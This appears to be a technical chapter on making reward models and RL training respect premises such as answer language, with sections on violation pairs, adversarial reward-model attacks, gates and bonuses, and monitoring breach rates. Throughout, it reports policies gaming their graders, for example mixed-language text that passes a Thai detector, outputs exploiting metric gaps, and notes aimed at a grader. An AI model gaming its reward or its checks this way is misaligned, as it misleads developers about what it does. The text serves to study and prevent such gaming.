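A reward model can learn a missing weight only from data in which the premise varies. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, created such data for the question premise without collecting any new labels. They took 700,000 preference pairs and gave each prompt the answers to two other prompts, picked at random. Each prompt then has six answers, two written for it and four written for something else, which allows 14 new comparisons:

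- In eight of them, an answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt. This holds even for the answer that raters rejected, on the assumption that it is still a passable reply.
- In the other six, both answers belong to other prompts, and the label is a tie.

The ties are meant to stop the reward model from relying on length or formatting. If a long answer and a short one are both off-topic, neither should win. To limit the data, the researchers kept only comparisons on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million comparisons, including the original pairs.

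Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat prompts (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also used both reward models to label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Using the new reward model raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened its average answer from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the off-topic answers.

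The side effects are less predictable. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, repeated the method on 70,000 pairs and found the opposite pattern. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 82.9% to 91.4%, but accuracy on safety, which had improved in the original study, fell from 89.7% to 81.0%. Their reward model scored each answer separately, whereas the original model took both answers as input together, so they had to handle ties differently. Refusals may also have played a part, because the method labels "I can't help with that" as off-topic whenever it comes from another prompt, even though it is a good reply to many harmful requests.

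Random answers are also much easier to reject than answers to a nearby question. Lu and colleagues had a language model lengthen good answers, once staying on topic and once drifting slightly off it. An ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version in 50.0% of pairs, no better than chance. Their method adds a signal based on how well a small network can reconstruct the prompt from the answer, which raised the figure to 64.2%. The test set had only about 100 pairs, so both figures are uncertain by roughly 10 points. The signal also tends to treat refusals as off-topic, and the researchers switched it off for the most extreme 7% of training pairs.

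The ties in RRM could weaken the language premise. If the data contain questions in several languages, RRM might give the kettle question a Ukrainian answer about bicycles and an English one about tax, and label them a tie. That label pushes the weight on language towards zero. Other comparisons increase that weight, because the relevant Ukrainian answer also beats irrelevant English ones. Neither study measured which effect is stronger.

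#### Synthetic errors in translation metrics

Developers of translation metrics deliberately write examples that breach a premise. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic training examples in seven categories, each scored from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The table shows how often the metric correctly ranked such an example against the original translation, with and without the synthetic training data.

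| Category | Construction | Score | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No text | 25 | 53.6% | 97.3% |
| Gibberish | Random words in the target language | 25 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Unrelated | Another fluent sentence in the target language | 25 | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Incomplete | A sentence, or 20–80% of the words, removed | 5–25 | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| Duplicated | The translation given twice | 25 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
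| Missing punctuation | The final mark removed | 1 | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| Human translation | The reference translation itself | 0 | 72.9% | 75.1% |

Very little synthetic data was enough, with one example per category for every 5,000 ordinary examples in the last stage of training. Performance on missing punctuation did not improve, possibly because some of the human translations used for these examples were too flawed to deserve a score as good as 1.

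None of the seven categories covers output in the wrong language. The gibberish and the unrelated sentences were in the target language, so training on them could not make the metric penalise output in other languages. The translation policy described earlier exploited this gap.

A smaller policy in the same project repeated every translation. Juraska and colleagues had prepared training examples for this repetition but left them out because the metric already ranked nearly all duplicates below the originals. However, a metric can rank duplicates correctly and still penalize them too little to deter a policy from producing them.

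Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, added random sentences, translations of similar but different sentences, and phrases repeated up to ten times. They then planted single errors in correct translations. The larger version of the metric flagged no error in 0% to 3% of translations with a wrong number and about 7% of those with a wrong name. They conclude that COMET's earlier weakness on numbers and names seems fixed.

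The test does not fully support that conclusion. The COMET that Amrhein and Sennrich retrained also handled planted errors better, but translations selected with it still contained more wrong numbers than those selected with older metrics. Guerreiro and colleagues did not run this harder test. Their additions also did not obviously help with language, since xCOMET gave the Korean translation in the earlier example a high score.

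#### Letting an attacker find the errors

Synthetic categories cover only the failures that someone thought of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to find others:

1. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. Its reward was r₁ − λr₂, with λ well above 1, as long as r₁ exceeded the average score for ordinary answers to the prompt.
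2. They kept the answers on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly.
3. They paired each of these, as the rejected answer, with an ordinary answer of above-average score, added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, and retrained the first reward model from scratch.
4. They repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

The attack succeeded against three leading reward models of the time. In 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model, human judges agreed that the highly scored answer was worse. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

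Policies trained on a repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The whole procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

This method works poorly for premises that nearly all training answers meet. If both reward models were trained on all-Ukrainian pairs and both ignore language, switching to English changes neither r₁ nor r₂, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss errors that all the reward models share. Adding violation pairs directly would be simpler for language.

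### Training the policy on violation pairs

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, gave violation pairs to the policy instead of the grader. They took about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a Korean answer as the chosen one and an English version as the rejected one. Their training method, ORPO, combines ordinary training on the chosen answer with a penalty based on the odds of both:

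loss = −log P(chosen) − 0.1 × log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

P is the model's probability of giving an answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and the odds are P/(1 − P). The two answers differ mainly in language, so the second term lowers the probability of English.

The table gives the share of answers in which more than 90% of the sentences were almost entirely Korean. SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters and OLMo2 has 7 billion.

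| Temperature | SmolLM2 before | SmolLM2 after | OLMo2 before | OLMo2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 92.6% | 99.9% | 71.2% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 88.5% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 71.2% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 96.8% |

Scores on a Korean multiple-choice test did not fall noticeably. Ordinary training on the Korean answers alone worked nearly as well, so the rejected answers may have added little. They did have some effect on the model's probabilities, since ORPO made mixed-language text less probable, relative to Korean text, than the other methods did. DPO, which learns only from the difference between the two answers, was much less reliable at keeping the models in Korean. This would fit the suggestion by Marchisio and colleagues that some preference methods lower the probability of both answers.

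Starting reinforcement learning with almost no English answers should slow any drift towards English. But Lee and colleagues did not test whether this low rate of English survives reinforcement learning, and a later experiment gives reason to doubt it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of reasoning in five languages, including Korean and Thai. After this training, 83% of the lines in its reasoning were in the language of the question. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness then cut this to 1%. The examples had included ten times as much English reasoning, which gave the model a strong alternative, but the initial training was clearly not enough to keep its reasoning in the language of the question.

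### A good enough answer can outbid a bonus

A separate term in the reward stays in effect throughout reinforcement learning. It can be a bonus for the right language or a gate like the one in the translation experiment.

The earlier group of eight answers to the kettle question shows the difference. The reward model gives content a weight of 4 and ignores language. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes without a language term, with a bonus of 0.5 for Ukrainian, and with a gate that sets the score of English answers to −1. Without the gate, the worst possible score is 0.

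| Answers | Content | No language term | Bonus of 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in English | 0.9 | +1.34 | +0.72 | −1.71 |
| Two in Ukrainian | 0.8 | +0.45 | +1.04 | +0.81 |
| Two in Ukrainian | 0.7 | −0.45 | −0.24 | +0.57 |
| Two in Ukrainian | 0.6 | −1.34 | −1.53 | +0.33 |

The English answers score 0.8 points higher on content than the Ukrainian average, so a bonus of 0.5 slows the drift to English but does not stop it. Any bonus above 0.8 would reverse the drift in this group. To outweigh every possible difference in content, the bonus would have to exceed 4, and the answers would then rank in the same order as under the gate.

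The gate also has a drawback. The very low English scores increase the standard deviation, so the best and worst Ukrainian answers are only 0.48 apart, compared with 2.57 under the bonus. Even the vaguest Ukrainian answer gains probability. As long as breaches are common, the policy mostly learns to write in Ukrainian and learns little about limescale.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, tested both kinds of term on mathematics problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They call their gated model M-Thinker. They built it from small versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and wanted both the reasoning and the answer in the language of the question. The reward was

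- −1, if either part is in the wrong language or the format is wrong
- correctness × (1 + alignment), otherwise

Correctness is 1 or 0. Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and is a judge's estimate of how closely the reasoning follows the model's own correct solution in English. For comparison, the researchers trained another model with 0.9 for a correct answer plus a bonus of 0.1 for the right language. These are the results for the smaller model, averaged over the five languages:

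| Reward | Right language | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and bonus | 0.0% | 46.8% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and gate | 99.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Correctness, gate and alignment | 99.2% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| The same, after a second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 42.5% |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, and the gate accounts for the whole difference between them. When the researchers removed the gate but kept the alignment term, the model again never used the right language.

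The reward formula explains why such a small bonus can fail. Answering in English gives up 0.1 but may raise the chance of earning 0.9. This increases the expected reward if it makes a correct answer more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points, more likely. We can roughly estimate this advantage by comparing the accuracy of the model trained only for correctness, which answered in English, with that of M-Thinker after one round. The difference was 14 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one. With the bonus, the larger model kept the right language in 76% of its answers, and its failures were mostly in Korean, where the difference was largest, at 13 points. The estimate does not explain why the smaller model also abandoned Portuguese, where the difference was only 7 points.

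Correct answers fell from 50.0% to 31.7% under the gate. The alignment term and a second round of training recovered more than half of the loss, although the model trained only for correctness did not get a second round. The language rewards for Llama in Ukrainian, described earlier, lowered its score by 7 to 9 points. But a correct answer in English doesn't help a user who can't read English. M-Thinker gave far more correct answers in the right language than the original model, which did so only 3.9% of the time.

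M-Thinker did not learn a general rule to answer in the user's language. After the second round, the smaller model answered 99% of Vietnamese questions in Vietnamese but only 11% of Arabic questions in Arabic, though neither language was in its training data.

### Mixed text that passes the detector

The program langdetect both supplied M-Thinker's reward and measured its use of the right language. A policy that had learned to pass langdetect's check without writing properly in the language would therefore still have scored 99%.

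In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported this behaviour in their own reproduction of M-Thinker. In one example, the model's reasoning about a Thai question mixed Thai, Chinese and English in a way that would be very hard to read. The answer was correct, and langdetect rated the whole text as Thai with a probability above 99.9999%.

Wang and colleagues measured language line by line instead, after removing the mathematics. The table shows averages over five languages for their 4-billion-parameter model:

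| Reward | Lines in the right language | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1% | 32.9% |
| Correctness and a bonus of 0.1, whole text checked | 93% | 26.8% |
| M-Thinker's reward | 86% | 35.2% |
| Correctness and a bonus of 0.1, lines checked | 98% | 33.0% |

They suggest that the alignment term caused the mixing. The judge rewarded reasoning that matched the English solution, and the policy could most easily match it by reasoning in English or Chinese and adding enough Thai to pass the check. The second row gives this explanation some support, because that run used the same kind of check without an alignment judge and mixed languages less. But that run also used a bonus instead of a gate. Training with a gate and no alignment term would separate the effects of these two differences.

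The second row also complicates the case against small bonuses. A bonus of 0.1 kept 93% of lines in the right language here, but it failed completely in the smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained. Much of the difference probably arose because this model already wrote most of its reasoning in the right language before reinforcement learning, whereas the original version of the smaller model did so in only 6% of its answers.

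In the last row, Wang and colleagues gave the bonus only if enough lines of a correct answer were in the right language. The threshold began at 10% of lines and rose by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%, whenever at least 90% of the correct, properly formatted answers met it. The model first learned to mix languages and then gradually replaced its English lines. Accuracy was about the same as when only correctness was rewarded, and in an 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.8 points lower. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of lines in the right language, with no threshold, the model changed language sooner but was less accurate throughout training. The loss of accuracy from a language reward therefore seems to depend partly on how quickly the reward forces the change.

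A policy could get around a check on lines by putting all its English into one very long line. The longest lines grew, but at least 96.7% of them were in the right language, and a judge found mixed text in at most 1.6%. This is good evidence that the policy had not learned to exploit this loophole by the end of training.

### Which language does the user want?

All these terms enforce some version of "answer in the language of the question", but the actual premise is "answer in the language the user wants". The two differ in cases such as the English cover letter mentioned earlier.

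Training data can fit both the intended rule and a wrong one. The early model that Raj and colleagues trained only on Indian-language data answered English prompts in Indian scripts, probably because "use the user's language" and "use an Indian language" both fit that data.

Even when the wanted language is clear, a fixed rule can penalize good answers. Lee and colleagues note that rules cannot distinguish language confusion from legitimate foreign words such as abbreviations. An answer about limescale might quote the English label on a packet of citric acid to help the user find it in a shop. If a program wrongly flags 5% of good Ukrainian answers, each with a content score of 3.2, the gate in the example lowers the reward of each flagged answer by 4.2 points, or 0.21 averaged over all good Ukrainian answers. With the bonus of 0.5, the average loss would be only 0.025. A gate therefore becomes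 more dangerous as the detector becomes less reliable. The errors fall on answers that quote labels or name foreign products, so the policy would learn to leave such details out.

Developers can reduce both problems by recording the wanted language for each training prompt in advance. A person or a judge can choose it after reading the whole conversation, and the policy cannot influence the choice. During training, a program only has to compare each line with the recorded language, making some allowance for names and quotations. The prompts should include cases where the wanted language differs from the language of the question. Developers would still need to watch for bias substitution, such as a shift in length or tone.

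### Rules, judges and premises without a reliable test

For other premises too, the choice between a rule and a judge depends on how much of the premise a program can see:

| Premise | Most suitable check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A rule, once someone has recorded the wanted language | Foreign names, quotations and mixed text |
| Format, for a program | A rule | A lenient parser may accept errors |
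| Format, for a person | A judge | The best layout depends on the situation |
| Question | A judge or a retrained reward model | Answers to a closely related question |
| Side effects | A rule for forbidden actions and a judge for the rest | The log must record everything the model did |
| Scope | No reliable test yet | Useful additions look much like unwanted ones |
| Addressee | No reliable test yet | The same sentence can serve the user or the grader |

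A gate works best for checks that rarely make mistakes, such as whether the function named in a tool's description exists in its code. Judges are less dependable. In 2025, Lee and colleagues considered them too unreliable to measure language confusion, and the judge in the *LIFT* experiments missed most breaches. Newer judges may do better, but a developer should measure a judge's errors on violation pairs before letting it give an answer the lowest score.

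A length limit could keep answers within scope and is easy to enforce, but it would also remove a safety warning that the user needs. To keep answers addressed to the user, a rule could reject any that mention a grader or a score. This would catch the most obvious notes to the grader, but a policy could keep the reward by writing "this answer covers every step" instead.

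## How can premises be checked while training runs?

Developers usually follow a training run by its average reward, which can rise smoothly while the model drifts. Suppose the average score on the kettle question rises from 3.0, as in the earlier group of eight answers, to 3.6. The policy may have learned to write better Ukrainian answers, with a content value of 0.9, or it may have switched entirely to English answers that already had that value. If the reward gives language no weight, the reward curve is the same in both cases.

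Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, produced a run of this kind. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on worked mathematics solutions in six languages until it reasoned in the language of the question. Reinforcement learning followed, with one version of the reward for correct answers only and another that also counted language. Both versions penalised overlong responses, and neither run had a KL penalty. These are averages over five languages other than English:

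| | Before | Correctness only | Correctness and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.4% | 60.5% | 60.1% |
| Reasoning in the right language | 99.4% | 8.7% | 99.8% |
| Unfinished or looping | 21.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Correct, finished and in the right language | 60.2% | 5.0% | 60.0% |

The reward rose in both runs. A developer who also tracked accuracy and unfinished responses would still have thought the first run had succeeded, because accuracy held steady, the looping stopped, and only the language measurement showed the problem.

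### What to log

The breach rate is the share of sampled outputs that break a given premise. Developers can measure it before training and at regular intervals during training, using a fixed set of prompts and a test that is not part of the reward. Premises about scope and addressee have no reliable automatic test, so someone has to read a sample of the outputs.

The prompts should leave the premise unstated, since coding agents overstepped less when the prompt spelled out their permissions. They should also cover tasks absent from training, because drift can carry over to those tasks, as it did in the model that shifted to Chinese reasoning.

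Responses generated during training are a useful supplement because they already exist. Li and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step in the correctness-only run, so a language check could have covered all 256 responses per step with very little extra compute.

### How many outputs are enough?

If a share p of outputs break a premise, the chance of seeing at least one breach in n independent outputs is

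1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs breach a premise, the chance of seeing at least one breach in 300 outputs is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If n outputs contain no breach, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used this rule for a model that never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 responses to Greek questions, so its true rate of reasoning in Greek is probably below 0.3%.

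It takes far more outputs to notice that a rate has doubled. In 300 outputs, we expect three breaches at a rate of 1% and six at 2%, but chance variation is so large that the worse checkpoint shows no more breaches than the better one about a fifth of the time. The number needed from each checkpoint is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Larger rises are much cheaper to detect:

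| Rates to tell apart | Outputs from each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 3,100 |
| 1% and 5% | 380 |
| 1% and 10% | 130 |

These figures assume one output per prompt. Several outputs for the same prompt tend to break a premise together, so they add less information than outputs for different prompts. With m outputs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, n outputs are worth n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Li and colleagues tested 70 problems with 16 responses each. At a correlation of 0.5, those 1,120 responses would be worth about 130 independent ones. To account for this, they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole problems rather than single responses.

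Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Checking six premises in ten languages takes 60 comparisons, and about three will look significant by chance at the 5% level. Retesting the flagged comparisons on fresh outputs removes most of the false alarms.

### Why one overall rate is not enough

Before this training, Qwen3-4B reasoned in the right language 39.8% of the time on average across five languages. That average was far from the rate in any single language, which was above 99% in Chinese and Russian and at most 0.1% in Spanish, French and Arabic. The larger Qwen3-8B did not follow the same pattern, and reasoned in Russian on only 34.6% of Russian questions.

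An overall rate can also hide a complete failure in a small group of prompts. If 2.5% of the test prompts are in Ukrainian and every answer to them switches to English, the overall breach rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points. A sample of 300 would contain only seven or eight Ukrainian prompts, so a developer who wants to detect a 1% breach rate in Ukrainian needs 300 Ukrainian prompts.

Tasks need the same treatment because the incentive to drift can differ between them, as it did between office tools and mathematics in Raj and colleagues' multilingual run.

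### Safeguards fixed before training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos planned their checks in advance. They had fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek about Greek questions, but it left out the requested answer line in 24% of its responses. They hoped to fix this with GRPO without losing the Greek reasoning. Their four runs used the same 2,000 prompts and differed only in the reward. The first rewarded correct, finished and properly formatted answers. The second added a term for language, the third also rewarded following explicit language instructions, and the fourth gave random rewards.

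| Safeguard | Rule set before training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the draft reward | The reward must withstand 28 attempts to cheat it | Carried out, and exposed three exploits |
| Random-reward control | Withdraw any result that the control matches | Carried out, and the control stayed close to the starting model |
| Fidelity floor | At least 97.0% of reasoning on Greek questions must be in Greek | Checked after training, when the lowest result was 98.0% |
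| Stopping conditions | Stop if outputs lose their variety, length passes twice the baseline, reward rises along with missing answer lines, or a reward term reaches its maximum early | In force, but never triggered |

The attacks included fluent Greek filler with no calculation, answers that listed many numbers, and English text hidden in code blocks. The draft reward gave full marks to the filler, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos required the reasoning to contain an intermediate value other than the answer. Such attacks cannot reveal a reward term that never receives its input. In a pilot, the term for obeying instructions did not receive the instructions and scored zero without any error message, so they added a check for this failure too.

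The control gives good evidence that the reward caused the improvement in format. Missing answer lines fell from 24.1% to between 2.5% and 5.6% in the three real runs, but only to 22.1% with random rewards. A control like this can also help explain drift. If the model drifts just as much under random rewards, the grader is probably not the cause. If it drifts only under the real reward, the next step is to test the grader on violation pairs.

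The test of the floor had 5,156 questions, enough to detect a fall from 98% to 97%. Such a fall means that breaches rise from 2% to 3%, which takes about 5,100 outputs per checkpoint to detect. But the researchers evaluated only the final checkpoints, and none of the stopping conditions concerned language, so a model could have stopped reasoning in Greek early in a run that continued to the end.

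The safeguards against drift therefore remain largely untested, because even the run without a language term kept 98.2% of its reasoning in Greek. With a similar reward, the model trained by Li and colleagues almost stopped reasoning in the right language. Length of training may explain part of the difference. The four Greek runs used 16,000 responses each and the run by Li and colleagues about 179,000, so the absence of drift in a short run is weak evidence that a longer one is safe. The model in the longer run also looped far more often in other languages than in English, which favored switching to English.

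Monitoring software can also fail. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured their starting model again, only 1.1% of responses lacked the answer line, instead of the expected 24%, because a default setting had turned off the model's reasoning. They noticed the error because they already knew what the result should be, which is a good reason to include the starting checkpoint in every round of checks.

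### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and how long the company took to find the cause. A list of premises is unlikely to include one that rules out this habit.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

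The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in all others.

The team then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, so this grader favoured the habit rather than being neutral towards it. Because the team compared whole outputs and did not edit single words, the result does not show how much of the extra reward came from the creatures and how much from the playful style around them.

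OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, where occasional mentions of goblins might be welcome. But mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Developers therefore need to monitor model outputs in conditions where a reward never applies. OpenAI also reuses model outputs as training examples, which can pass a behavior on to later models.

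In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5's example data mentioned goblins and gremlins many times, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The model used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against using them to Codex, its coding agent.

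Earlier detection would have required searching for changes that nobody had listed. A developer can count every word in the outputs of two checkpoints, then read outputs containing the words whose use has grown most. If a word starts out in one answer in 10,000, reliably detecting a 175% rise takes about 130,000 answers from each checkpoint. A long training run produces that many outputs anyway, and counting words takes little compute.

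*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) reports a similar check on a model trained to rewrite texts so that they are hard to translate. As training went on, the model reused the same constructions across many inputs. The researchers tracked grammar, naturalness and the frequency of common word pairs, and chose a checkpoint that balanced these measures against translation difficulty rather than the one that reduced translation quality the most.

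### Stop, roll back or change the reward

Stopping training and keeping an earlier checkpoint works well if most of the improvement came before the drift. It works badly if the two happened together, as when Llama switched from Ukrainian to English while its accuracy rose. In that case, going back to an earlier checkpoint would also have lost much of the gain in accuracy.

A developer can change the reward and continue the run only while the policy still produces some answers that meet the premise. When 92% of answers break the premise, about half of all groups of eight answers contain at least one that meets it. At 99%, only 8% of groups do, and fewer still if answers to the same prompt tend to break the premise together. At that point, it makes more sense to return to an earlier checkpoint and restart with the new reward.

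Li and colleagues changed a reward partway through their language-rewarded run. It began as

0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × language

Under this formula, a wrong answer in the right language earns 0.3, and wrong answers collected between 44% and 82% of all reward over most of the recorded steps. At step 200 the researchers switched to

correctness × (0.7 + 0.3 × language)

which pays nothing for a wrong answer. Late in each phase, the share of training outputs that were both correct and in the right language was 20.5% under the old formula and 43.8% under the new one. A separate test did not show the same improvement. The share of problems with at least one correct, finished solution in the right language was 83.4% before the switch and 81.7% at the end. This measure is lenient, because one success in 16 attempts is enough, and the researchers also changed the batch size and length limit. The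 new formula closes an obvious loophole, but the evidence that it produced a better model is mixed.

Another option is to blend the model from before reinforcement learning with the one from after it. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) does this to reduce drift caused by the reward, even though its reward already includes a language gate:

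blended weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

A developer would have to measure the breach rate at several values of α, because a model halfway between two others does not necessarily behave halfway between them.

It is best to decide before a run starts what will stop it, when nobody has yet seen how much reward would be lost by stopping. For the Ukrainian assistant, suppose 1% of answers are in English at the start. A reasonable rule would be to check the answers to 400 Ukrainian prompts every 25 steps, and to pause if the share in English is significantly above 1% in two separate samples. This would usually catch a rise to 5%. Llama lost most of its Ukrainian between steps 100 and 250, so checks every 500 steps could have missed the whole change.

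### When the measure becomes part of the reward

If a test's breach rate shows drift and the test is then added to the reward, the policy learns to pass the test. A low breach rate is then no longer good evidence that the policy meets the premise. For example, one model learned from its reward to write a mixture of Thai, Chinese and English that passed as pure Thai.

Liu and colleagues ran the same risk in their translation experiment. They used the program GlotLID both to enforce the target language in the reward and to measure how often the trained models used the right language. They had added the masking program because early tests showed that GlotLID alone could not reliably recognise text that mixed languages. The higher overlap with human translations and the preferences of human raters are better evidence that the translations improved, because neither depends on GlotLID.

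A developer can put one detector in the reward and keep a different one for monitoring. The two should agree closely before training. Li and colleagues compared their language detector with a judge on 609 responses and found a correlation of 0.979. If the detector in the reward later classifies 99% of answers as Ukrainian and the monitoring detector classifies only 85% that way, the policy has probably learned to exploit the detector in the reward, and someone should read the answers on which the two disagree.

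The second detector also becomes less independent if developers keep revising the reward until the detector's results look good. Choosing among ten checkpoints optimizes against a measure far less than thousands of training updates do, but the effect accumulates over many revisions. Developers can estimate the breach rate more reliably with a final set of prompts that nobody uses until the reward and the checkpoint are settled.
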